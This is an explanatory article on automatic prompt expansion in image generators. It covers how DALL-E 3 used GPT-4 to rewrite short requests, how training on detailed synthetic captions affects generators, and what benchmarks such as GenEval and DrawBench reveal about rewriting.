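# Automatic prompt expansion: how AI systems rewrite short requests before generating images and text

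## What prompt expansion is and where it sits in an image system

Prompt expansion is the automatic rewriting of a user's request into a more detailed one before an AI system generates anything from it. It is best documented in image generation, where a user types a few words, a language model turns them into a paragraph of description, and an image model makes a picture from that paragraph. The user may never see the expanded text. Developers and researchers also call this step upsampling, revision, transformation or enhancement.

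Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2023 image generator DALL-E 3, give a small example. They started from the five words "A bird scaring a scarecrow" and passed them to GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest language model. GPT-4 returned two sentences of 54 words, in which a bird swoops towards a scarecrow and the scarecrow trembles. Most of the detail is new:

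- The bird is big and brightly colored, with a wide wingspan, and it shrieks as it dives.
- The scarecrow is old and worn, in torn clothes and a straw hat.
- The scene is a field in sunshine.
- The scarecrow shakes as if it had come alive and were afraid.

Some of this is filler, and a shriek cannot appear in a still picture. The trembling is more useful because scarecrows normally frighten birds, and an image model can easily miss the single verb that reverses this in the original sentence. Betker and colleagues argue that rewriting helps in such cases because it spells out relationships that a comparatively small image model would struggle to learn. The size of the bird is a guess, and it changes the joke for a user who found the idea funny because they imagined a sparrow.

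In another of their examples, most of the words in a sentence about a small boat are badly misspelled. GPT-4 corrected the spelling and, in the same pass, put the boat on a calm lake under a warm sun with birds overhead.

### The chain from request to picture

The steps run in this order:

user prompt → rewriter → expanded prompt → generator → image

The user prompt is what the person typed. The rewriter is the language model that turns it into the expanded prompt, and the generator is the model that makes the image.

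A language model has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment from the ones before it. Given an instruction to write detailed image descriptions, followed by a short request, it continues with a plausible description. Betker and colleagues reasoned informally that GPT-4 would probably be good at inventing the details of a picture because it was already good at stories and poems. But unless the user has said more elsewhere in the conversation, those details are only plausible, because the rewriter has information about what usually goes with birds, fields and scarecrows but not about which bird the user had in mind.

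A text encoder first converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, because the generator cannot work on words directly. A diffusion model, a common type of generator, then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using those numbers to guide each step towards a picture that fits the text. In the models that Betker and colleagues built for their experiments, the encoder was a language model called T5, and the generator removed noise from a compressed grid of 32 by 32 cells that represented an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The encoding can lose information. T5 represents whole words as single units, which the researchers suspected was why DALL-E 3 often dropped or added letters when it drew writing inside a picture.

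The generator learns how words relate to pictures from captions, the text that accompanies images in the training data. Captions often come from alt text, the short description attached to an image on a web page, and many of these lack detail or are wrong. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on long captions written by another model, and a generator trained this way works best with long prompts.

The generator receives only the expanded prompt, so it cannot use any detail the rewriter leaves out. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected more than 26,000 rewritten prompts from three commercial systems. One of their requests to DALL-E 3 was "an opposition politician in Australia". The expanded prompt describes a generic politician with neutral features, neat hair and a dark suit, with the Sydney Opera House behind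 and a koala in a eucalyptus tree in front, but it omits the word "opposition". The generator therefore had no indication that the politician was in opposition, though it is unclear how a picture would show that.

In ChatGPT, the model that talked with the user also rewrote the request. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document about the image model's risks and safeguards, describes GPT-4 as conversing with the user and then writing the prompt for DALL-E 3, adding detail where the request is vague. This lets people ask for pictures in sentences that do not describe a picture. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, a user explains that they are writing a school report on cirrus clouds, want photorealistic images that show how wispy these are, and will compare them with their own photos of cumulonimbus clouds from the day before. Only the cirrus clouds belong in the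 image, but a generator that received the whole message might well draw both kinds of cloud, or a classroom.

Rewriting was one of several controls OpenAI used with DALL-E 3. ChatGPT refused some requests, and the company also used lists of blocked terms. Classifiers, models that sort material into categories such as allowed and disallowed, checked the user's messages before generation and the image afterwards. These other controls block requests or images, while rewriting lets a request through in altered form, so the user gets a picture and may see no sign that the request was changed.

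### What a short prompt leaves open

A picture of "a couple" has to show details that those words leave out, such as the people's ages, faces, clothes and surroundings. When Urman and colleagues sent "a couple" to Google's Imagen 4, the expanded prompt described a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, though the request had specified neither their genders nor a setting. The prompt also settles their clothes (khaki shorts and a blue linen shirt for him, a white sundress for her), the color of her hair, and the orange, pink and purple of the sky reflected in the wet sand.

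When a prompt is underspecified, meaning it leaves open details the picture must show, the user can specify them by writing more, or the rewriter can add them. Otherwise the generator fills them in, usually favoring whatever was common in its training data. OpenAI reports that DALL-E 3 by default produced a disproportionate number of people who looked White, female and young, and that without countermeasures it could return very similar images again and again for the same underspecified prompt. So if a user turns expansion off but keeps the prompt short, the generator, rather than the user, determines the missing details.

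A rewriter's choices are easier to inspect than a generator's because they exist as text. Anyone with access to the expanded prompt can read that the couple is a man and a woman on a beach. A generator's choices appear only in the images, and it takes many images to notice a pattern.

### From hand-written style words to automatic rewriting

Before language models expanded prompts, users did it by hand. People using the generators of 2021 and 2022 found that certain phrases made images look better, so they added many of them. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2022), which draws on three months of studying this community on Twitter, shows the prompt "ufo landing" growing in stages as "daguerreotype" (an early kind of photograph), "trending on /r/art" (a Reddit forum) and the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski are added in turn. One community guide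 recommended a fixed order of medium, subject, artists, details and the name of an image site. *Prompting AI Art* (2023) lists "8k" and "unreal engine" among the phrases known as quality boosters. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found "detailed" in 30% of about 2.2 million prompts written for the generator Stable Diffusion, and "artstation", the name of a portfolio site for artists, in 22%.

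Practitioners called this skill prompt engineering, and OpenAI presented DALL-E 3 as a way to avoid it. OpenAI's *About DALL·E 3* says that existing systems tended to ignore words, "forcing users to learn prompt engineering", and that ChatGPT will automatically write tailored, detailed prompts. The model reached paying ChatGPT users on October 19, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023). A week later, in *Now add a walrus*, the software developer Willison (2023) called it a fascinating feature that users did not prompt DALL-E 3 directly.

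The language model adds different kinds of detail than users did. Xie and colleagues classed 25 of the 50 most frequent terms in the prompts they studied as describing form (medium, style, level of detail) and only nine as describing the subject. A user who added "daguerreotype" to "ufo landing" changed the picture's style but not its subject. GPT-4's version of the scarecrow sentence, by contrast, adds a place, clothing and an emotion. Because users wrote their own additions, they could also delete any phrase whose effect they disliked.

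Xie and colleagues also found that images made from longer prompts tended to get higher user ratings. This is weak evidence that automatic expansion helps, because practiced users probably wrote longer prompts and also chose their words better, and the extra words came from people who knew what they wanted.

Image generation has since become an everyday activity. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, up from the more than 3 billion reported two months earlier in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Many of these images may come from requests that no rewriter altered, but if a rewriter changed the request behind just one in a hundred, that would still be 40 million images a week.

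### Three purposes in one rewrite

OpenAI's system card describes a single process, called prompt transformation, that serves several purposes. ChatGPT rewrites the user's text so that DALL-E 3 produces better pictures. The rewrite also makes the request comply with company policy, for example by removing the names of public figures and replacing branded objects with generic ones. It also adds specific attributes to people the user didn't describe, which lets OpenAI influence who appears in the images.

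Suppose a user asks for a named film star drinking a named brand of cola. A rewriter with these instructions could replace the star with an unnamed person, make the can generic, give the person an age and an ethnicity, and add a café with afternoon light. The user would get one paragraph that doesn't identify the purpose of each phrase.

Real cases are similar. Urman and colleagues sent DALL-E 3 the words "a family" and got back five people at a picnic in a sunny park. The mother is East Asian, the father is Caucasian, and the three children are Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. The park and picnic basket were presumably added to improve the picture, and the ethnicities seem to be an attempt to vary who is depicted. In the Australian politician example, the "neutral features" may be a precaution against drawing a real person, while the opera house and koala are scenery. These are inferences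 from the wording. Only OpenAI could confirm which instruction produced which phrase, and a language model following several instructions at once may not treat them separately.

This makes the effects of expansion hard to measure separately. A comparison of images made with and without rewriting captures everything the rewriter did. People may prefer the rewritten version for its richer scenery, but the comparison also includes the effects of any names the rewriter removed and any ethnicities it added. Urman and colleagues fed original and rewritten prompts to two generators that have no rewriter of their own. This is a good way to separate the rewriter's influence from the generator's, but it doesn't show which of the rewriter's purposes caused a given effect.

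The purposes can also conflict. An attribute added for variety may contradict what the user had in mind, and OpenAI's system card acknowledges that automatic transformations may change a prompt's meaning and may not match individual preferences. When one rewrite makes all the changes, a user who could only turn the whole step on or off would have to give up the corrected spelling to remove the koala.

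## How training on detailed captions makes generators follow long descriptions

An expanded prompt is useful only if the generator can follow a long description. Generators in 2022 often failed to do this, skipping words or attaching a color to the wrong object. Betker and colleagues suspected that poor training captions were the main cause. To address this, they used a captioner, a model that describes images, to recaption the whole training set, and they trained the generator mostly on the new captions.

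### What is wrong with web captions

People rarely write alt text as a full description. Web accessibility guidelines ask for the meaning and intent of an image, as Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, so a portrait may carry only the sitter's name and the photographer's, with nothing about clothes, posture or background. Betker and colleagues list the usual omissions:

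- objects that seem too ordinary to mention, such as the sink in a kitchen
- where things are and how many of them there are
- colors and sizes
- any writing visible in the picture

Some alt text has little to do with the image. In LAION, the web-scraped collection behind Stable Diffusion, Segalis and colleagues found a photo of a motorcycle whose alt text gives the make and model and then continues with "Black Bedroom Furniture Sets". They asked people to rate captions for 100 random images on a scale of 1 to 5, considering both faithfulness and completeness, and the alt text averaged 2.9.

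This could teach a generator to ignore words. In training, the generator gets a noisy image and its caption, and it adjusts its parameters to remove the noise more accurately. A word influences those adjustments only if it helps to predict the picture. The word "bedroom" doesn't help to predict a picture of a motorcycle. "Near" and "three" would help, but people mostly leave them out of captions even when they apply. So the generator can do quite well by relying on the main nouns and filling in whatever usually accompanies them.

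Stable Diffusion 1.4 behaved similarly. When Segalis and colleagues asked for "A pizza near a pineapple", it put the pineapple on the pizza, presumably because pineapples near pizzas are usually on them. Given "A red bench and a yellow clock", it tended to apply both colors to both objects or to drop one of them.

### Building the captioner

Betker and colleagues started from an ordinary language model. Training adjusts its parameters Θ so that each token (a word or piece of a word) becomes as probable as possible given the *k* tokens before it:

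$$L(t)=\sum_j \log P(t_j \mid t_{j-k},\ldots,t_{j-1};\Theta)$$

A captioner needs the image as well. Feeding in every pixel would be very inefficient, so the team used CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training makes the embedding of an image similar to the embedding of a text that fits it. Writing *F(i)* for the embedding of image *i*, the objective becomes:

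$$L(t,i)=\sum_j \log P(t_j \mid t_{j-k},\ldots,t_{j-1};z_j;F(i);\Theta)$$

(Betker and colleagues leave the term $z_j$ undefined.) The important change is *F(i)*, which lets the model predict each word from the image as well as from the words before it. After training, the model can therefore write a caption for an image that has none.

The researchers trained this captioner on their existing pairs of images and captions, so it learned to imitate those captions, including their tendency to omit details. They corrected this by fine-tuning the captioner, which means training it further on a small, specially chosen dataset. They fine-tuned one version on captions that describe only the main subject, and another on long captions that also cover the surroundings, background, visible text, style and coloring. They then used both versions to caption every image in the training set.

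The alt text for one photo of a bathtub was "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", which is an advertisement. A short replacement caption reads "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". A longer replacement, at 75 words, omits the wooden floor but describes a freestanding white tub against a wooden wall with glass-like panels, three pendant lights above the tub, a large window and a potted plant. A generator can learn something about "three", "above" and "pendant" from the longer caption, but much less from its phrase "a touch of sophistication", which corresponds to no particular part of the picture.

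The new captions are sometimes wrong. For another photo, the short caption describes a jar of rhubarb liqueur, but the long one describes rhubarb pieces waiting to be pickled.

### Testing the type of caption and the blend

To test whether recaptioning helps, Betker and colleagues trained generators that were identical except for their captions. Each ran for 500,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, or about a billion images in total, counting repeats. One generator learned only from the original captions, another from 95% short synthetic captions, and a third from 95% descriptive ones. (The remaining 5% were original captions.)

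The team then generated 50,000 images with each model and computed their CLIP scores. This score takes the embedding of the image, $z_i$, and the embedding of the caption, $z_t$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

$$C(z_i,z_t)=\frac{z_i\cdot z_t}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_t\rVert}$$

The researchers averaged this over all the images and multiplied by 100. They report the results as curves, without a table of final scores. When they tested with original captions, both generators trained on synthetic captions were slightly ahead, on a chart whose axis runs only from 25.8 to 27.2. With descriptive captions, the lead was much clearer, and scores ranged from roughly 31 to 33.5.

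The clearer result is less convincing because the test captions came from the same captioner that had written most of one generator's training text, which gave that generator an advantage in style alone. The end of a caption as long as the bathtub one may also not have counted, because CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. The recaptioned generators' small lead on original captions is better evidence, since those captions were unlike most of the text these generators had learned from. Betker and colleagues concluded that synthetic captions had no downside, but later work disputes this.

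To test the blend of captions, the researchers trained four generators with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive synthetic captions. They dropped the 65% version partway through because it was far behind on every evaluation. Among the others, a higher share of synthetic captions always gave a higher CLIP score, though all the scores in the chart fell between 29.1 and 29.8. These scores don't match those from the comparison of caption types, even though both tests are labeled as using original captions. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy, so the scores are mainly useful for comparisons within each chart.

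Although results improved with more synthetic text, Betker and colleagues kept 5% of the original captions because they worried that the generator would become dependent on quirks of the captioner. They give the example of a generator whose training captions all begin with a space, which then works badly on any prompt that doesn't. A captioner might also end every caption with a period, start every one with "a", or write captions of about the same length, without anyone noticing. Captions written by many different people break up such patterns, so each time an image came up in training, the system picked the original or the synthetic caption at random, with fixed odds. This is a sensible precaution, but the researchers did not train a generator on 100% synthetic captions for comparison, so they did not measure what the original captions contribute.

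OpenAI used the 95% blend for DALL-E 3, which beat DALL-E 2 on every prompt-following measure the team reported. Betker and colleagues warn against crediting captions alone, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements that they lacked the time and computing power to test separately. The controlled comparisons are therefore the better evidence about captions, and they show a smaller effect.

### An independent test at Google

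Segalis and colleagues at Google developed much the same method, called RECAP, at the same time. They fine-tuned an existing captioner, PaLI, on just 100 handwritten examples so that it could produce either a short caption or a detailed one of a sentence or two. They used it to recaption 10 million LAION images, then continued training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the recaptioned images.

As a control, a second copy of Stable Diffusion received the same additional training on the same images, but with the original alt text. Any improvement that came only from more training or nicer pictures should appear in that copy too.

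| Captions in the additional training | FID (lower is better) | Object accuracy | Positional alignment | Images judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 17.87 | 78.90 | 57.60 | 29.25% |
| Original alt text | 17.53 | 78.99 | 57.40 | 33.4% |
| Short | 14.85 | 79.81 | 60.00 | – |
| Long | 15.61 | 84.59 | 63.27 | – |
| Half short, half long | 14.84 | 84.34 | 62.42 | 48.06% |

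FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones, and a lower number means that the two sets look more alike overall. Object accuracy measures how often an automatic detector finds the requested objects. For the last column, people selected the images that strictly followed the prompt and had no major deformities. (Those ratings used versions with a million steps of additional training, and the other columns used 250,000.)

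The copy trained on alt text barely improved its automatic scores, so the new captions account for nearly all of RECAP's gain on those measures. In the human ratings, the alt-text copy gained about 4 percentage points, while RECAP gained almost 19. More than half of RECAP's images still failed, though the prompts were fairly ordinary.

Short captions improved FID but did little for object accuracy, while long captions raised object accuracy by more than 5 points. Segalis and colleagues suggest that short captions help because they resemble the test prompts, which averaged about ten words, and that long captions help because the generator learns more from each image. Mixing the two kept most of both gains.

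### Faults that pass from captioner to generator

A generator trained on synthetic captions also inherits the captioner's weaknesses. Betker and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 is unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind", and they attribute this to their captioner, which was also unreliable about placement. If "left" is wrong in a large share of captions, it predicts little about the picture, and the generator learns to ignore it, as it would bad alt text.

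The captioner also often invented a genus and species when it described a botanical drawing, even when the correct name was printed in the drawing. With birds, it either made up the species or left it out. As a result, DALL-E 3 was poor at drawing specific plants, and the team shows a failed attempt at *Arum dioscoridis*.

In these cases, alt text can be better than its replacement. The alt text of the motorcycle photo called the machine a Ducati, but RECAP's short caption, "A green benelli motorcycle", names a different manufacturer. For one picture in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, a study of caption design by Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), the alt text identifies a female white-bellied blue flycatcher, while one of the synthetic captions is "Bird on a ledge".

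In training captions, inventing a detail seems to be worse than omitting one. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) compares generators trained on captions that vary in precision (how much of the caption is true of the image) and recall (how much of the image the caption covers). Increasing either improves the match between text and image, but precision has the larger effect. Consistent with this, when Brack and colleagues tried three captioners, the generator that followed prompts best was trained on captions from the strongest one, which invented the least. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared five captioners for *i1*, an openly documented image generator from Princeton, and also found that the choice made a substantial difference.

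Developers have since tried to repair particular faults:

- *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a captioner that receives the web text along with the image when the two match moderately well, so that names and specific entities survive the rewriting.
- For *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a separate text-recognition model reads any writing in the picture first and passes it to the captioner.
- The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) includes "knowledge captions", which add background information that is not visible in the image.

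The last of these addresses a problem that more accurate image recognition cannot fix. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) shows a photo captioned "Blood Donor Cats" on the web. A captioner wrote instead that a cat with a white nose and white whiskers is looking up. The new caption may well be accurate, but it leaves out that the picture is about blood donation.

Captions also affect who appears in the images. Brack and colleagues trained generators on the same pictures with different captions, then asked for people in 150 occupations. The gender balance varied with the captions but did not always match them. Men made up less than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions, but around 80% of those in the generated images. The researchers suspect the data contained too few psychologists to have much influence.

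### Length and information

*Training Design for Text-to-Image Models*, published by Hugging Face, reports the strongest result in favor of long captions. PRX's developers trained the generator twice, changing only the captions. A typical short caption was "A rabbit sitting on top of a wooden table." The long caption for the same picture is a full paragraph that mentions a red toy-sized wheelbarrow, an apple, fallen leaves and the direction the rabbit is facing. FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, was 18.20 with long captions and 36.84 with short ones.

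The developers argue that a paragraph full of conditions is easier to learn from than a single line. Many pictures fit "a rabbit on a table", so a generator given only that caption has to produce a sort of average of them. A long caption rules out most of those pictures.

RECAP's short captions, by contrast, gave a slightly better FID than its long ones. The two results may not conflict, because Segalis and colleagues started from a generator that already worked and tested it with short prompts.

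Longer captions do not always contain more information, though. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote out a detailed annotation of one image as prose at four lengths, always covering the same objects and relationships. When a trained generator reconstructed the image from each version, the longer texts gave essentially no better results. The team also trained separate generators on prose captions of different richness, with the same images and computing budget, and the learning curves overlapped.

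Chen and colleagues propose that what matters is how much the caption reveals about the image, and they measure this with a quantity called grounded perplexity gain. A judge model *M*, which can process both images and text, estimates the probability of each token in caption *y* twice, once with the image *I* and once without it:

$$\mathrm{GPG}(y,I)=\sum_t m_t\,\log\frac{P_M(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,I)}{P_M(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

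Here $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that carry content and 0 for the rest. Suppose the judge gives the word "three" in the bathtub caption a probability of 5% without the photo and 80% with it. The word adds log(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8, to the total. The probability of "sophistication" might rise only from 10% to 11%, which adds 0.1. Across 15 caption set-ups, the generator's final training error fell roughly in a straight line as this total rose. Caption length predicted the error poorly.

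This helps to explain the rabbit result. PRX's one-line caption left out the wheelbarrow and the apple, whereas even the shortest reconstruction caption named everything the longest one did. A longer caption helps when it adds objects, but mostly not when it only adds adjectives to objects already named. The results of *CaptionQA* (2025), a test of how well captions can stand in for images, are consistent with this. Lengthening captions from an average of 21 words to 317 achieved 99% of the benefit of lengthening them to 471.

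Chen and colleagues got further improvement by replacing prose captions with structured ones. These have labeled fields for each object's attributes, position and depth, for lighting, and for relations between objects. Training error kept falling as they filled in more fields. Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues also argue for a consistent caption structure in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*. The relation between caption information and training error holds for one training recipe, but it may not hold for much larger generators.

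### What long captions cost

Experiments by Brack and colleagues cast doubt on the conclusion that synthetic captions have no downside. They continued training an early version of Stable Diffusion on a million images, in the same order each time, and changed only the captions. They then tested the resulting models on 1,085 subjects, each written as prompts of four lengths, to see how the effect of the training captions depended on prompt length.

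The generator trained on long, accurate captions followed prompts better than the one trained on the original web captions, but its images scored lower on an automatic measure of attractiveness. Both had learned from the same pictures. Brack and colleagues think that a small generator has to divide its capacity between learning what good-looking images have in common, which helps most when the captions are mostly noise, and learning what the words mean, which helps more when the captions are informative. If this is right, the trade-off should shrink in larger models, which they did not test.

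The loss was worst for short prompts. Images often came out bland, with plain gray backgrounds, and several images from one prompt looked much alike. For "fog rolling into New York City", a generator trained on web captions gave more varied pictures than the one trained on detailed captions. The detailed captions had described every aspect of each training image, so when a prompt left something out, the generator tended to choose the most generic option.

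Long prompts reduce variety too, because each added detail excludes some possible pictures. In *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025), every generator tested produced less varied images from a full long prompt than from its first sentence alone.

Varying the length of the training captions removed most of the damage. Brack and colleagues gave each image a caption of random length, and the resulting generator scored best on their main measure of prompt following, recovered much of the lost attractiveness and lost less variety. On a second benchmark it scored 0.650, compared with 0.658 for training on long captions only and 0.602 for web captions, so random lengths probably reduce accuracy little, if at all. Showing a new caption on each pass through the data brought no clear benefit, and captions written in the voices of a poet,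 a chef or a detective made the generator noticeably worse at following prompts.

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes training on captions at several levels of detail as the dominant practice in industry. Developers use different proportions. The survey reports that LongCat-Image uses its most detailed captions 65% of the time. *GPIC* (2026), an open collection of images for training generators, has 9% long captions, 45% medium, 45% short and 1% lists of keywords. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling among three caption lengths that average about 21, 77 and 235 tokens. The survey also covers Z-Image, which adds captions that imitate real users' incomplete requests. The PRX developers suggest training on long captions first, then briefly on a mixture.

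Zeng and colleagues trained generators on different mixes of short and long captions and tested them on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects and their attributes. The generator trained only on short captions scored 0.47, and the one trained only on long captions scored 0.17. But when a language model first expanded the test prompts, the short-caption generator scored 0.60 and the long-caption generator scored 0.73. Zeng and colleagues caution that GenEval may not track human judgment well. They still trained their final model only on long captions and added a rewriter to expand prompts before the model receives them.

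## Why a generator trained on long captions needs expanded prompts

A generator trained almost entirely on long captions does worst on short prompts, which are what people usually type. Its training captions were mostly whole paragraphs, so a prompt like "a dog" is far outside its training distribution. Betker and colleagues point out that generative models give poor results on such inputs. They concluded that their generators would work best if given only highly descriptive prompts, and they had GPT-4 write them.

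An expanded prompt could help because it looks more like the text the generator learned from, or because it supplies knowledge or reasoning the generator lacks, such as what a misspelled word means. If resemblance were the only reason, a better mix of training captions could make the rewriter unnecessary. But if added knowledge matters, a rewriter should help almost any generator, whatever captions it was trained on.

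### The system as two probabilities

Let *u* be the user prompt, *c* the expanded prompt and *x* the image. The whole system is then:

$$p(x\mid u)=\sum_c q(c\mid u)\,p(x\mid c)$$

The factor *q(c|u)* is the probability that the rewriter turns the user prompt *u* into the expanded prompt *c*. The factor *p(x|c)* is the probability that the generator produces the image *x* from *c*. Many expanded prompts could produce the same image, so the formula multiplies the two probabilities for each expanded prompt and adds up the results.

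This assumes that the generator never receives the user prompt, as in DALL-E 3. *WeGen* (2025) describes a chat-based image model that writes a detailed description and then generates the image from both the description and the user prompt, so its second factor is *p(x|u,c)*. A detail missing from the description can therefore still reach the image.

The mismatch affects only the generator's factor, *p(x|c)*. The generator produces good images when the prompt *c* resembles its training captions and worse ones when *c* is very short. A rewriter avoids this problem by choosing prompts that the generator handles well, but nothing in the formula ensures that those prompts match what the user meant. If the rewriter describes the wrong scene, a better generator will only draw that scene more accurately.

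### Who chooses the breed

Suppose that a generator given "a dog" draws a golden retriever 40% of the time, a poodle 30%, a beagle 20% and a husky 10%. Entropy measures this variety in bits:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i\approx 1.85$$

If a generator draws four dog breeds equally often, the entropy of the breed is 2 bits. If it always draws the same breed, the entropy is zero. When a rewriter always writes "golden retriever" into the prompt and the generator follows it, every picture shows a golden retriever, so the entropy falls to zero. The generator hasn't changed, but the rewriter now determines the breed.

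Expansion doesn't have to reduce variety, however. A formula in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* splits the total into two parts:

$$H(X\mid u)=\sum_c q(c\mid u)\,H(X\mid c)+I(X;C\mid u)$$

The first part is the average variety that remains once the expanded prompt is fixed. The second, called mutual information, is the variety that comes from the choice among expanded prompts. For the dog's breed, this gives:

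| What the rewriter does | Bits from the generator | Bits from the rewriter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on "a dog" unchanged | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Always writes "golden retriever" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks breeds at 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 0 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Picks each breed 25% of the time | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A user looking at the pictures couldn't tell the first case from the third. They differ in who could change the odds, because a developer can change a rewriter's habits with a new instruction, while changing the generator's habits usually requires more training.

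Real prompts can also reduce variety in details they don't mention. In one example from the same study, adding soft daylight and a shimmering silk gown to a prompt made the hairstyles and backgrounds more alike. So a long description of a golden retriever might also narrow the range of poses and gardens, even if it doesn't mention them.

Some researchers use the rewriter to add variety. WeGen samples a different detailed description each time, and *T-DIG* (2026) trains a rewriter to write several contrasting prompts at once. Its instructions require the rewriter to keep every stated detail in the user's own wording, let it change everything else, and limit each prompt to 20 words more than the original. They also warn against prompts that differ only in a detail such as the time of day. *DiverseVAR* (2025) reports that ordinary rewriting preserved image quality but added much less variety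 than the paper's own method. A prompt that is already specific also leaves less room for variety.

### Separating familiar length from added knowledge

Zeng and colleagues repeated each GenEval prompt 12 times, which made it longer without adding information. This raised the score of their generator, which was trained on long captions, from 0.17 to 0.49. When a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote the prompts instead, the score was 0.73.

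So repetition, which added no information, produced 0.32 of the 0.56-point improvement. This is good evidence for the mismatch between short prompts and long training captions, though the division is rough. Repetition may also emphasize the important words, since even the generator trained only on short captions improved from 0.47 to 0.55 with four copies of the prompt. A sentence repeated 12 times is still a strange caption, so part of the remaining 0.24 may come from more natural prose rather than added knowledge.

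The mismatch also works in reverse. With 20 copies of each prompt, the short-caption generator fell to 0.24, about half its original score.

GenEval's prompts require little knowledge, but other prompts need more interpretation. Betker and colleagues used, for example, "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter". In GPT-4's expanded version, a person at a pizza counter holds a gigantic quarter and the cashier hands over a tiny pizza. The generator no longer has to infer who holds what, or which object is too big and which is too small.

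Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the rewriter's own ability matters. They kept the generator and the format of the expanded prompts fixed and varied only the rewriter, using language models from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. The score on GenEval++, a harder test of the same kind, rose from 46.4% to 86.8%. Because the format was fixed, resemblance to the training captions can't easily explain so large a difference. Part of the difference, though, is due to the smallest model, which often got stuck in repetitive loops before it finished a valid prompt. At every larger size, letting the rewriter reason before writing improved the images further.

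More text doesn't always help, either. Chen and colleagues gave five open generators increasingly long prose prompts, with the generators' usual rewriters switched off. For all five, a judge model rated the images from the longest prompts lower than those from the shortest. This doesn't contradict the repetition result, because these generators probably already handled the shortest prompts well. But it does mean that a rewriter should stop adding words once the prompt is long enough.

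### DALL-E 3 on DrawBench

Betker and colleagues at OpenAI tested expansion on DrawBench, a set of prompts that includes scrambled spelling, counting tasks and unlikely combinations of objects. They generated four images per prompt with each of three generators, first from the original prompts and then from GPT-4's expansions. GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, judged each image correct or incorrect.

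| Generator | Original prompts | Expanded prompts | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

Expansion removed more than a third of DALL-E 3's errors but less than a tenth of the errors made by the other two generators. We would expect this difference if the mismatch explanation is right, because DALL-E 3 was trained mostly on long captions and should benefit most from prompts that resemble them.

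But the three generators differ in many other ways. DALL-E 3 was the strongest on the original prompts, and a stronger generator may make better use of extra detail. Stable Diffusion XL also encodes text with CLIP, which accepts at most 77 tokens. GPT-4's instructions allowed up to 80 words, so Stable Diffusion XL may not have received the end of some expanded prompts.

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL still gained a few points, which suggests that some of GPT-4's corrections and clarifications help even generators that don't depend on long prompts. DALL-E 3 was more than 20 points ahead of both on the original prompts, so short prompts can't have hurt it as badly as they hurt Zeng and colleagues' long-caption generator. The few original captions in DALL-E 3's training may have helped.

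Zeng and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for the mismatch because their generators differed only in their training captions. Rewriting the prompts raised the long-caption generator's score by 0.56 and the short-caption generator's score by 0.13.

### What OpenAI's two tests could detect

GPT-V compared each image with the original DrawBench prompt, even when the generator was given the expanded one. This was the right comparison because it tests the rewriter as well as the generator. If GPT-4 had dropped the pizza when it expanded the prompt, the image would have failed.

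However, the instructions told GPT-V to ignore any objects the prompt did not mention. GPT-4's pizza scene also includes toppings in the background and a group of amazed customers. A user who wanted a plain drawing of a coin and a pizza might dislike these additions, but the image would still count as correct under the instructions. The rule is reasonable for comparing generators, since nearly every picture contains something the prompt left out. But because of this rule, the rise from 70.4% to 81.0% shows that the system delivered the requested things more often, not whether the unrequested additions made the images worse.

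GPT-V was also no better than random at judging prompt following on some types of prompt, including those that required counting objects. Betker and colleagues therefore added a human comparison on DrawBench, in which people preferred DALL-E 3 too.

The main human test of DALL-E 3's prompt following used 170 captions chosen to represent typical requests. Raters saw two images side by side and picked the one that better matched the caption. DALL-E 3 won clearly, with an Elo score (a rating computed from these choices) of 153.3, compared with −104.8 for Midjourney 5.2 and −189.5 for Stable Diffusion XL.

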